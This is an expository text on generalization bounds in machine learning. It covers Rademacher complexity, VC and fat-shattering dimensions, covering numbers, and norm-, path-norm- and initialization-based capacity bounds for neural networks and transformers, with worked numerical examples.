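The 0-1 loss of a real-valued score is not Lipschitz, since it jumps from 1 to 0 as the score changes sign. Bandeira and colleagues therefore replace it with a ramp. For two classes, the margin on an example is the label times the score. The ramp loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line as the margin grows, and reaches 0 at a margin of γ. It is never below the 0-1 loss, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. For any γ fixed in advance, the error rate is then at most

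average ramp loss on the training set + (2/γ)·Rad(F) + sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2N))

### Linear functions with a norm limit

Let F be the set of linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and let every input have norm at most r. For fixed signs, we maximise w·v/N over w, where v = s_1·x_1 + … + s_N·x_N. The best w points in the direction of v and has length B, so the maximum is B·‖v‖/N.

The average of ‖v‖ is at most the square root of the average of ‖v‖². When we expand ‖v‖², the product of two different points carries the sign s_i·s_j, which averages to zero. Only the N squared norms remain, and each is at most r². So the average of ‖v‖ is at most r·sqrt(N), and

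Rad_S(F) ≤ B·r/sqrt(N)

In the form sqrt(C/N), the capacity C is B²r², which does not depend on the number of features. With B = 10, r = 1 and N = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.10, whether there are ten features or a million. Linear classifiers with a million features and an intercept have a VC dimension of 1,000,001, so the VC bound gives no guarantee at this sample size.

The formula is close to the true value if all inputs have norm r. It is exact if the inputs are also at right angles to one another. If they all lie along one line through the origin, the true value is about 0.08, while the formula gives 0.10.

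With γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate is the average ramp loss plus a complexity term of 0.20 and a confidence term of 0.012. Halving B reduces the complexity term to 0.10, so the total added to the loss falls from 0.212 to 0.112. Halving the complexity term without changing B would take four times as many examples.

Bandeira and colleagues extend the result to kernel methods, which measure the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their feature vectors. The Gaussian kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but every feature vector has norm 1, so the bound is still B/sqrt(N). *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar bounds for neural networks of any width whose weights have bounded norm.

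But r can grow with the number of features. Abbara and colleagues take inputs with d independent features, each of variance one, so a typical input has norm sqrt(d). With B = 1, the complexity is then sqrt(d/N), the same rate as for the VC dimension. For a million such features and N = 10,000, it is 10. A norm limit gives a useful bound in high dimensions only if the inputs have small norms, for instance because most features are close to zero.

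### Recovering the VC rate

Massart's lemma covers the case in which F takes only M different sets of values on the sample, all between −1 and 1. Then

Rad_S(F) ≤ sqrt(2·ln M / N)

The proof bounds the maximum using a sum of exponentials. For any λ > 0, the average maximum of the M signed sums is at most (ln M)/λ + λN/2. Setting λ = sqrt(2·ln M/N) makes this bound equal to sqrt(2N·ln M), and dividing by N gives the lemma.

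For classifiers, M is the number of labellings of the sample, which the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits to (eN/d_VC)^d_VC. The complexity is then at most sqrt(2·d_VC·ln(eN/d_VC)/N), which is the VC rate. With N = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.35 for d_VC = 100 and 0.14 for d_VC = 10. Lampert's version of the VC bound gives the same figures. Bartlett and Mendelson conclude that their bounds can never be much worse than VC bounds.

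Rademacher bounds can be much tighter than VC bounds when the class can label the sample in only a few ways. For example, sine classifiers can label the whole numbers from 1 to 10 in at most 1,024 ways, so for samples of N = 10,000 drawn from those numbers, Massart's lemma gives a complexity of at most about 0.037. This advantage disappears on the least favourable distribution. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin note that for every class of classifiers, some distribution P makes the complexity at least a constant times sqrt(d_VC/N).

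Massart's lemma still treats similar functions as unrelated. For rays on 10,000 points it gives a bound of 0.043, while the exact value is 0.016. Covering numbers account for similarity. The covering number M(e) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in F is within e of one of them, where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the sample. There are 10,001 different rays on 10,000 points, but 200 evenly spaced ones are enough to put every ray within 0.1 of one of them, because each ray differs from its nearest representative on at most 25 points.

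Dudley's integral combines the covers at all scales. For functions with values between −1 and 1, a common form is

Rad_S(F) ≤ (12/sqrt(N)) · ∫ sqrt(ln M(e)) de, with e running from 0 to 1

This formula expresses chaining. There are roughly M(e) corrections of size e, which add about e·sqrt(ln M(e)/N) to the maximum, and the integral sums these contributions over finer and finer corrections. David Haussler proved that for a class of VC dimension d_VC, ln M(e) is at most of order d_VC·ln(1/e) for small e, whatever the sample size. The integral is then at most a constant times sqrt(d_VC), and the factor ln(N/d_VC) disappears.

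Dudley's integral has a better rate than Massart's lemma but a larger constant. For rays on 10,000 points, it gives a bound of about 0.19, more than four times the one from Massart's lemma. It gives the smaller bound only when the number of points N exceeds roughly 10^75, so its better rate has no practical value for this class.

### VC dimension with a margin

The VC dimension can depend on details of a function that hardly affect its values. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give the example of a small network with one adjustable weight, w. It adds a ripple of height α to the ReLU, a standard neural-network component that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. For positive inputs and large enough w, the network computes 2α·sin(wx). The sign of this output can shatter sets of any size, so the VC dimension is infinite however small α is, whereas the same network without the ripple has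 a small, constant VC dimension.

The fat-shattering dimension is unaffected by such ripples because it requires a margin. A class shatters n points with margin γ if we can assign a level to each point so that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least γ above the level at the points labelled +1 and at least γ below it at the points labelled −1. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters with margin γ. If any positive margin is allowed, this becomes ordinary shattering for real-valued functions, and the corresponding dimension is the pseudodimension.

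The non-increasing functions on the line with values between −1 and 1 have infinite pseudodimension, but their fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale γ > 0. For any two neighbouring points, one labelling requires a function that is γ below the level on the left and γ above the level on the right. Since the function cannot rise, the left level must be at least 2γ higher than the right. The values span a range of only 2, so at most 1/γ points fit. The fat-shattering dimension is 10 at γ = 0.1 and 100 at γ = 0.01.

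For linear functions with norm at most B, the earlier calculation also bounds the fat-shattering dimension. If the class shatters n points with margin γ, then for every pattern of signs some function is at least γ above the level at each positive point and at least γ below it at each negative point. The levels average to zero over random signs, so the Rademacher complexity on those points is at least γ. It is also at most B·r/sqrt(n), so n is at most (B·r/γ)². With B = 10, r = 1 and γ = 1, the class can shatter at most 100 points, and halving B reduces this limit to 25.

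Bartlett and Mendelson show that if this dimension grows like (1/γ)^p as γ shrinks, the complexity falls as 1/sqrt(N) for p below 2. For p above 2, their bound falls only as 1/N^(1/p), up to logarithms. At p = 4, halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. So for very rich classes of real-valued functions, there may be no fixed capacity C that gives a bound of the form sqrt(C/N).

### How restrictions change the complexity

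A restriction can never raise Rademacher complexity, as the monotonicity result already showed. Whether it lowers the complexity depends on which functions it removes.

Multiplying every function by a constant c multiplies the complexity by |c|, which is why halving B halves the bound when γ is fixed. However, halving the weights of a linear classifier also halves every margin and leaves every predicted label unchanged. The bound depends on B/γ, so B = 10 with γ = 1 and B = 5 with γ = 0.5 both give 0.20. Using B = 5 with γ = 1 reduces it to 0.10, but this is useful only if the smaller class still contains a classifier that reaches a margin of 1 on most training examples. Otherwise the average ramp loss rises and may cancel the gain.

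Taking the convex hull of a class, which means adding all weighted averages of its functions, does not change its complexity. For any fixed signs, the score of an average is the average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the score of the best function in the average. On any sample, every non-increasing function with values between −1 and 1 is a weighted average of rays, so the class of all such functions also has complexity 0.016 on 10,000 points.

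Restricting the non-increasing functions to the rays lowers the pseudodimension from infinity to 1, which suggests a huge gain, but leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. Rademacher complexity is the better guide to the worst gap because of the two-sided bound above.

The same rule applies to a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, as in the Lasso, a regression method that tends to produce sparse weights. If that sum is at most B, every allowed function is a weighted average of 2d simple functions, each with a weight of B or −B on one of the d features and zero elsewhere. For features between −1 and 1, Massart's lemma then bounds the Rademacher complexity by B·sqrt(2·ln(2d)/N). With B = 1, N = 10,000 and a million features, the bound is 0.054. Cutting the features to a thousand lowers it only to 0.039.

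The convex-hull rule applies to average scores but not to the labels given by their signs, so the class of all majority votes among linear classifiers can have much higher complexity than the class of linear classifiers itself. The margin bound still applies to votes, but its complexity term is multiplied by 1/γ, where γ is the margin. If the winning side leads by a wide margin on most training examples, the bound does not depend on the number of voters.

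### Estimating it, and why it stays a worst case

To estimate the Rademacher complexity of a class of classifiers, one replaces the training labels with coin tosses, finds the classifier in the class with the lowest error on them, and subtracts twice that error from one. If the best classifier gets 45% of the random labels wrong, the estimate is 0.10. If it fits them all, as large neural networks nearly do, the estimate is 1 and the generalization bound is vacuous.

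Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that calculating Rademacher complexity exactly for a sample of N points would take 2^N rounds of empirical risk minimisation, one for each pattern of signs. A single round is often enough for an estimate. Bartlett and Mendelson proved a concentration result which implies that, for N = 10,000, one sample and one set of random signs give a value within 0.03 of the expected complexity with at least 95% probability.

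Even that single round can be too hard to compute, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, and no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The problem is easy if some linear classifier makes no errors, but random labels on a large sample seldom allow that. If an algorithm stops short of the minimum, the training error it finds is too high, so the complexity estimate is too low and is no longer a valid upper bound. In practice, people often use a formula such as B·r/sqrt(N), which is valid but may be loose.

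A correct value of the Rademacher complexity can also be far above the learned model's generalization gap, because the maximum is over the whole class. For 0-1 loss, the complexity does not depend on the true labels, so the bound is the same whether the labels follow a simple rule or come from coin tosses. The bound is quite accurate for coin-toss labels. Every classifier then has a risk of 1/2 and the lowest training error averages (1 − Rad(H))/2, so the average gap under ERM is exactly Rad(H)/2.

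Abbara and colleagues compared this with labels that follow a rule. They used methods from statistical physics to calculate the complexity for inputs with d independent Gaussian features. For linear classifiers without an intercept, the complexity is essentially 1 when N is below 2d, and falls in proportion to sqrt(d/N) when N is far above 2d. They also studied a committee machine, a small network that takes a vote among K linear classifiers. When another committee machine of the same size generated the labels, the error of a typical network that fitted the data fell in proportion to K·d/N, and the complexity fell roughly in proportion to sqrt(K·d/N).

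Part of this difference comes from the form of the bound, because the learned network can match the rule exactly and this realizable case allows faster rates. For squared loss, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give a bound on the order of the squared complexity, up to logarithmic factors, when some function in the class has zero risk. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson developed local Rademacher complexity, which takes the maximum only over functions with small error and can give faster rates in other cases too.

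## Which capacity measures are used for neural networks?

The Rademacher complexity of a large neural network is too hard to calculate exactly, so theorists bound capacity using quantities that are easier to calculate: the number of weights, their size, or how far training has moved them.

The networks in this section have L layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, and every layer except the last then applies the ReLU to each entry of the result. The running example has 316 inputs, ten hidden layers of 316 units and one output, so L = 11 and the number of weights is W = 1,002,037, including the constant added at each unit. It has N = 50,000 training examples, the same number as in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

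### Counting weights and layers

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, found how the VC dimension of ReLU networks depends on W and L. The largest VC dimension that such a network can have lies between

c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W

for two constants c and C. The factor W is no surprise, since each weight is something to adjust. The factor L appears because a deep network can pack several labels into one weight. In the lower-bound construction, the binary digits of a weight are the labels of several points. The input selects a weight and a digit, the first layer fetches the weight, and the later layers extract the digit. With eight layers and a million weights, about 906,000 weights can hold 12 labels each while the rest do the decoding, so the network shatters about 10.9 million points.

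The proof of the upper bound fixes the inputs and lets the weights vary. As long as no ReLU switches on or off for any input, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and its degree grows with depth. Such polynomials divide the space of weights into regions, and the number of regions limits the number of labellings. The explicit version of the theorem replaces L with an effective depth, which is the number of layers from a weight's layer to the output, averaged over all weights. Weights near the input therefore count for more. In the running example, the effective depth is 6.5 and the VC dimension is at most 140 million.

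With 50,000 examples, sqrt(d_VC/N) is 53 for the upper bound of 140 million, and 15 for the eight-layer network that shatters 10.9 million points. The generalization gap cannot exceed 1, so both figures are vacuous. The ghost-sample bound would need about 6 billion examples to fall below 1. Finite precision helps, but a million 32-bit weights give at most 2^(32 million) functions, for which the finite-class bound is still 15.

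Removing weights or layers lowers the VC dimension. Without five of its ten hidden layers, the example network has a VC dimension of at most 39 million, which reduces sqrt(d_VC/N) from 53 to 28. Limiting the size of the weights does not lower the VC dimension, because a ReLU network's weights can be shrunk without changing the labels it predicts.

### Products of layer norms

For linear functions, limiting the norm of the weights to B gives a complexity of at most B·r/sqrt(N), where r is the largest norm of any input. A network has one matrix per layer, and two matrix norms matter most. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Since the ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, a change in the input can grow by at most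 a factor equal to the product of the spectral norms, which is why bounds for deep networks contain a product over layers.

The usual proof removes one layer at a time. Each removal brings out that layer's norm, plus a factor of 2 for getting rid of the ReLU, so the bound grows as 2^L even if every norm is 1. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoided this by taking an exponential first, removing the layers inside it, and taking a logarithm at the end. The factor 2^L then becomes L·ln 2, and a good choice of scale in the exponential reduces it to a square root. If M_j is the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer j, the result is

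Rad_S ≤ r·(sqrt(2·ln 2·L) + 1)·M_1·M_2·…·M_L / sqrt(N)

For the example network, with r = 1 and all norms equal to 1, this gives 0.022, whereas the older form gives about 9. The width does not appear in the formula.

Real layers have much larger norms. The usual random initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2/316 in this network, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. Each hidden layer then has a Frobenius norm of about 25, and the product of the ten norms is about 10^14. The bound is about 3 trillion before training starts. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that norms of 2 in every layer are enough to bring back the factor 2^L.

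Spectral norms are smaller, about 2.8 per hidden layer here, and their product is roughly 33,000. But Golowich and colleagues proved that limiting only the spectral norms cannot give a bound independent of width, because the worst-case complexity then includes an extra factor of the square root of the width.

Depth is different, and they give a neat reason to expect that some bound can ignore it. Take a network in which every hidden layer has a single unit. It computes the ReLU of a linear function, so its complexity depends on the product of its norms and not on how many layers share that product. For general networks they obtained a bound of order

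r·R·sqrt(ln(R/Γ)) / N^(1/4)

up to logarithms, where R limits the product of the Frobenius norms and Γ is a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. If R/Γ is moderate and the network is deep, some layer must be close to a matrix of rank one, which passes on essentially one number. Everything after it is then a function of one variable, and such functions have low complexity however many layers compute them. The price is the fourth root. Ignoring constants, at N = 50,000 this bound beats the previous one only beyond about 224·ln(R/Γ) layers.

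### Spectral complexity and the margin

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, kept the product of spectral norms and added a second factor that accounts for the width. Let s_i be the spectral norm of layer i. Choose a reference matrix for each layer before training (zero, for example), subtract it from the layer's weights, and let b_i be the sum of the lengths of the rows that remain. Each row holds the weights into one unit. The spectral complexity is

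S = s_1·s_2·…·s_L · [(b_1/s_1)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

and with probability at least 1 − delta, the error rate on new data is at most

(share of training examples with margin at most γ) + order of [ r·S·ln(h)/(γ·sqrt(N)) + sqrt(ln(1/delta)/N) ]

up to further logarithms, where h is the largest width. The product measures how strongly the network can amplify a difference between inputs. The ratio b_i/s_i measures how many units share the work in layer i. With zero as the reference it is 1 if a single unit has all the weight, and about 158 for a hidden layer of the example network at initialisation. The proof covers the class layer by layer with a finite set of representative matrices. An approximation error in an early layer grows on its way to the output, so the proof divides the permitted error among the layers, and the best division produces the odd-looking powers 2/3 and 3/2.

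Shrinking a layer, concentrating its weights on fewer units, or keeping it close to its reference matrix lowers the bound. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky suggest the identity matrix as the reference for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input.

As with linear classifiers, the bound divides by γ because rescaling the weights changes the margins but not the predicted labels. Depth makes the effect much larger. Doubling all the weights of an eleven-layer ReLU network without added constants multiplies every output by 2^11 = 2,048. This would make a bound based only on norms 2,048 times worse and one based only on margins 2,048 times better. With further scaling, the margin-only bound could "guarantee" good performance for a network that had memorised random labels. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out, a margin bound without the norms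 is therefore invalid, not just loose. The ratio of norm product to margin stays the same under this scaling.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and with random ones. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth. At the end of training, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but the margins divided by the spectral complexity were clearly smaller for random labels. By this normalized measure, the digit images of MNIST were easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which sorts similar photographs into 100 classes, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

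These comparisons between networks don't show how large the bound itself is. A version of the theorem with explicit constants multiplies r·S/(γ·sqrt(N)) by 72·ln(2h)·ln(N). At N = 50,000, h = 316 and r = 1, the complexity term is 22.5·S/γ. With zero reference matrices, eleven layers make S at least 36.5 times the product of the spectral norms, while no margin can exceed 1.4 times that product. The term is therefore at least 580 for any weights. Bringing this minimum below 1 would take about 90 billion examples or constants several hundred times smaller.

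### The path norm

Products of norms measure each layer separately, so they can greatly overstate a network's complexity. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 100 and an outgoing weight of 0, and another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 100. The network always outputs zero, yet the product of its two Frobenius norms is 10,000.

To compute the path norm, we multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output and add up the absolute values of these products. In the example it is 0. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the layer norms but not the function or the path norm. The idea grew out of limits on individual units. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) found that a per-unit limit gives a size-independent bound only if it applies to the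 sum of the absolute weights. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes per-unit limits as equivalent to a limit on paths.

There are far too many paths to list, but one forward pass gives the total: replace each weight with its absolute value, feed in a vector of ones, and add up the outputs. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended this calculation to networks with pooling and skip connections, though not to attention. For a plain ReLU network with path norm at most P, inputs with entries between −1 and 1, and a loss with Lipschitz constant c, their bound on the average gap is

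4·c·P·sqrt(L·ln 3 + ln(3·d_in·d_out)) / sqrt(N)

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs (d_in includes one extra input if the units have added constants). Depth and dimension matter little, so nearly everything depends on P.

Gonon and colleagues then evaluated the bound on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. The bound is informative only if the path norm is about 10 or less, but they measured 1.3 × 10^30. For deeper versions of the network, the path norm was too large to store as a 32-bit floating-point number.

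With random initial weights in the example network, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the signal keeps its size. The path norm ignores signs, so nothing cancels and each layer multiplies the total by about 20, giving 2 × 10^14 after eleven layers. Gonon and colleagues note that the proof allows for the case in which every input activates every path. Setting a weight to zero removes all the paths through it. Pruned versions of ResNet-18 had path norms up to 13 orders of magnitude lower, but these were still far too high.

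### Distance from initialisation

The bounds so far grow with the size of a network's random starting weights, although these were fixed before anyone looked at the data. Gradient training often moves the weights only a short distance compared with their size, especially in wide networks, so it makes sense to measure that distance instead. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound already allows this through its reference matrices, but it uses a sum of row lengths that can grow with the square root of the width even if the Frobenius distance stays fixed. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) removed the dependence on network size for networks with one hidden layer, but only for smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU.

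Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combined the distance with the path norm. Their networks have one hidden layer with m units. If training moves the incoming weights of unit j by a distance D_j, and its outgoing weight ends up at v_j, the measure is

κ = |v_1|·D_1 + |v_2|·D_2 + … + |v_m|·D_m

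For a single output and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the gap is then at most of order

‖v‖·A/sqrt(N) + κ·r/sqrt(N) + sqrt(ln(1/delta)/N)

up to logarithms. Here A² is the sum of the squared hidden activations at initialisation, averaged over the training inputs. The first term covers what the output layer can do with the random features it starts from, and the second covers what training adds by changing those features. The measure κ is never larger than the product of the Frobenius norms of v and of the change in the hidden weights, and it can be much smaller. If all 10,000 outgoing weights equal 0.01 and training moves only one unit, by a distance of 1, κ is 0.01 and the product is 1. Stopping training early, or penalising movement away from the starting weights, would lower κ.

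Lei and Xie tested the bound with all its constants on two binary tasks: telling 1s from 7s in 13,007 MNIST images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They trained ReLU networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units on MNIST (up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10), and the widest had more than 200 million weights. Their bound was the only one in the comparison that stayed below 1 in every setting, and it hardly changed with width.

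This is progress for a norm-based bound, since a VC bound would be useless at that size. But a bound below 1 shows little in a two-class problem. Guessing is wrong half the time, so only an error bound below 0.5 shows that the network has learned anything. The networks also had a single hidden layer and were trained only briefly, for at most 20 passes through MNIST and 50 through CIFAR-10.

### Transformers with bounded norms

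Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from the sequence. An average is never longer than the longest vector in it, so it is plausible that capacity need not grow much with the number of tokens.

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reviews a 2022 capacity bound for multi-layer attention networks. The bound grows only logarithmically with the sequence length and the hidden dimension, and it requires a limit on the sum of the Euclidean lengths of each weight matrix's columns. Trauger and Tewari later removed the dependence on sequence length by instead limiting the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. This limit is stricter, since for a column of 1,000 equal entries,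 that sum is about 32 times the column's Euclidean length. Both bounds decrease when the limit on the norm is lowered or the network has fewer layers.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) lists two further results. Truong's bounds are also independent of sequence length and depend on the norms and ranks of the matrices, so a low-rank restriction would lower them. Mwigo and Dasgupta's 2026 bounds cover shallow transformers whose weights stay close to their starting values during gradient descent. For deep transformers, the 2022 bound still contains factors that accumulate across layers, as with ordinary networks, so it can still be large even though it does not depend on sequence length.

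### Norms measured after training

The VC dimension depends only on the architecture, so we can bound it before training. Norm bounds also start from a class chosen in advance, such as all networks whose norm is at most B. In practice, people train first and then want to put the measured norm into the formula, which isn't valid as it stands. For each B, the guarantee fails on a small share of training sets, and if we choose B after seeing the data, our training set may be one on which the guarantee for that B fails.

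A union bound over nested norm balls lets us choose the ball after training. Before seeing the data, we list the classes with norm at most 1, at most 2, at most 3 and so on, and allow the guarantee for the k-th class to fail with probability delta/(k·(k+1)). These probabilities add up to delta, so all the guarantees hold at once with probability at least 1 − delta. After training, we can therefore use the guarantee for the smallest ball in the list that contains the learned function.

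This loosens the bound only slightly. Suppose a linear classifier trained on 10,000 examples has norm 9.3. We use the tenth ball, so B rises from 9.3 to 10, and ln(1/delta) becomes ln(110/delta). For delta = 0.05, the confidence term sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2N)) rises from 0.012 to 0.020.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky do the same with a grid over the margin, the size of the data and two norms for each layer. For the example network at its initial weights, with γ = 1, this raises the confidence term from about 0.02 to 0.16, which is negligible next to a complexity term of at least 580. The grid also keeps the bound valid when γ is chosen after training. The initial weights don't need a grid as long as they don't depend on the training data.

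In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) classify norm-based bounds for deep networks as computable but vacuous, and add that some contain constants nobody can evaluate. They classify VC bounds as neither computable nor informative, although the explicit upper bound used above can be computed with arithmetic alone. Most certificates that give useful numbers for deep networks rely on other quantities, such as compressibility. The one in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither weight norms nor a parameter count.

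| Measure | Inputs | Dependence on data | Cost to compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VC dimension (upper bound) | Number of weights, layers and units | None | Arithmetic only |
| Product of Frobenius norms | All weights, margin γ | Input norms, training margins | One pass over the weights, one over the training set |
| Spectral complexity | All weights, reference matrices, margin γ | Input norms, training margins | Largest singular value of each layer, one pass over the training set |
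| Path norm | All weights; margin γ for error rates | Largest input entries; training margins for error rates | One forward pass with absolute weights; one pass over the training set for margins |
| Path norm of the distance from initialisation (one hidden layer) | Initial and final weights | Input norms, initial activations | One pass over the weights, one over the training set |
| Transformer norm bounds | Column lengths or absolute entries of each matrix | Norms of the token vectors | One pass over the weights |

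## How much does restricting a class shrink the gap?

If the bound on the gap is of order sqrt(C/N), then replacing a class of capacity C with a subset of capacity C' multiplies the capacity term by sqrt(C'/C). Halving that term requires dividing the capacity by four, which has the same effect as using four times as much data. The confidence term stays the same, and logarithms alter the ratio slightly, as they did for the ghost-sample bound.

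The square-root rule predicts how a bound shrinks, and the gap itself need not follow it. The gap does follow it when the labels are coin tosses, because the average gap under ERM is then exactly half the Rademacher complexity. The linear classifiers studied by Abbara and colleagues have a complexity proportional to sqrt(d/N) on large samples, where d is the number of features and N the number of examples, so with such labels, removing three quarters of the features halves the gap. Other restrictions shrink the gap by much more than the rule predicts, and some do not shrink it at all.

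### Smaller classes with the same capacity

Linear classifiers with 99 features and an intercept have a VC dimension of 100, so they shatter some set of 100 points. Keeping only one classifier for each of the 2^100 labellings of that set reduces the class from infinite to finite. The smaller class still shatters the 100 points, so its VC dimension is still 100.

Suppose every input is one of those 100 points, all equally likely, and a separate coin toss decides each label. Both classes can label the points in every possible way, so the average gap under ERM is the same for both, about 0.040 at N = 10,000. The available bound improves from 0.35 (Lampert's VC bound) to 0.060 (the finite-class bound), but on this distribution the improvement comes entirely from better constants. On other distributions the smaller class may well have a smaller gap, which its VC dimension cannot show.

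Rademacher complexity can also stay the same when a class shrinks, because a class has the same complexity as its convex hull. For example, we can restrict the Lasso's class to its extreme points, the functions that are not averages of others in the class. With a thousand features, that leaves 2,000 functions, each of which uses a single feature. The Rademacher complexity is unchanged on every sample, but the approximation error may rise a great deal.

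Few parameters and many symmetries do not guarantee a low capacity either. Petersen and Sepliarskaia (2022), in *VC dimensions of group convolutional neural networks*, studied classifiers whose output stays the same under every transformation of the input in a group, such as the shifts of an image. Each classifier compares the input with a fixed pattern in all its transformed positions, adds a constant to each result, applies the ReLU, sums the values, adds a second constant and outputs the sign. Only the two constants are adjustable. Yet for a group of n transformations, some pattern gives a VC dimension of at least log2(n) − 2·log2(log2(n)) − 4. For about a million transformations (n = 2^20), that means at least 8, and their upper bound is 35. For infinite groups, the VC dimension can be arbitrarily large.

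A class with more symmetry can therefore have more capacity. This is consistent with the monotonicity result, because in this construction the class changes along with the group.

### An exact calculation for linear regression

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated the exact gain from a symmetry in linear regression with d independent Gaussian features of equal variance v. The label is θ·x plus noise of variance σ², and a group of transformations, such as all reorderings of the features, leaves the true weights θ unchanged. The weight vectors that the group leaves unchanged form a subspace S. Restricting the model to S removes the orthogonal subspace A. Averaging a weight vector over the whole group projects it onto S.

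If N > d + 1, projecting the least-squares fit onto S lowers its expected risk by

σ²·dim(A)/(N − d − 1)

This quantity, which Elesedy and Zaidi call a generalisation gap, is the difference between the risks of two models, not between a risk and a training error.

To derive it, split the fitted weights w into a part w_S in S and a part w_A in A. The group does not change the distribution of the inputs, so the predictions w_S·x and w_A·x are uncorrelated. Since θ lies in S,

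risk of w = σ² + average of ((w_S − θ)·x)² + average of (w_A·x)²

Projection removes only the last term. The same argument works for any predictor, including a neural network, as long as the target and the input distribution both have the symmetry, so averaging a model's predictions over all transformed copies of an input never raises the risk under squared loss. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that this supports test-time augmentation, a common trick in image recognition.

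We still need the size of w_A. Let X be the N × d matrix of training inputs and ξ the vector of label noise. Least squares gives w = θ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀξ, so w_A contains only noise. For given inputs, its average squared length is σ² times the trace of P_A(XᵀX)⁻¹, where P_A is the projection onto A. For Gaussian inputs, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is the identity matrix divided by v·(N − d − 1), and the trace of P_A is dim(A). Multiplying by v converts squared length to squared prediction error and cancels the v in the denominator, giving the formula.

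Elesedy and Zaidi work out two examples. If the target is invariant under every reordering of the features, all the weights must be equal, so S has one dimension and dim(A) = d − 1. If the target is invariant under a change of sign in the first feature, only the first weight must be zero, so dim(A) = 1. With d = 100, N = 200 and σ² = 1, the full fit has an estimation error of 100/99, or about 1.010. Projection reduces this error by 99/99, or 1, in the first example and by 1/99, or about 0.010, in the second.

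The formula does not depend on the number of transformations. Invariance to all 100! reorderings of 100 features gives the same gain as invariance to the 100 cyclic shifts, because the shifts alone force all the weights to be equal. For kernel methods, earlier work that Petersen and Sepliarskaia cite found that invariance improves sample complexity by a factor equal to the group size. The gain for a linear model cannot grow with the group size in this way, because invariance can remove at most d directions.

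### Projecting a fit and refitting

Projection happens after training, so the algorithm has still estimated all d weights. The alternative is to run least squares inside S from the start, which is what ERM over the restricted class would do. If S has m dimensions, the same formula for (XᵀX)⁻¹ applies with m in place of d:

estimation error after projecting = σ²·m/(N − d − 1)

estimation error after refitting = σ²·m/(N − m − 1)

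Refitting is better than projection whenever m < d. In a finite sample, the directions in S and A are correlated by chance, so estimating the useless weights as well makes the estimates of the useful ones less precise. Projection discards the useless weights but does not restore the lost precision.

| d = 100, N = 200, σ² = 1 | Full fit | Projected | Refitted | Full fit times sqrt(m/d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
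| All reorderings (m = 1) | 1.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.101 |
| One reflection (m = 99) | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.005 |

The last column applies the square-root rule, with the number of free weights as the capacity. The rule greatly underestimates the gain from the larger symmetry because the true function lies in the class and squared loss is flat near its minimum. A typical error in the weights is of order sqrt(d/N), and the risk grows with the square of that error, so the risk is of order d/N.

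The generalisation gap in the strict sense behaves the same way. The average training error of least squares is σ²·(1 − d/N), so the average gap is σ²·d·(1/N + 1/(N − d − 1)). In the table's setting, restricting the full class to the one-dimensional class reduces this gap from 1.51 to 0.010, a factor of 150. When N is far above d, the gap is close to 2σ²d/N, so restricting the class from d to m weights multiplies it by about m/d rather than sqrt(m/d).

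With fewer examples than features (N < d − 1), projecting the smallest-norm solution still helps, and part of the gain remains even without label noise. The formula diverges near N = d. All these results assume that the symmetry holds exactly. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) analyses what happens when it holds only partly.

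### What the capacity measures could have shown

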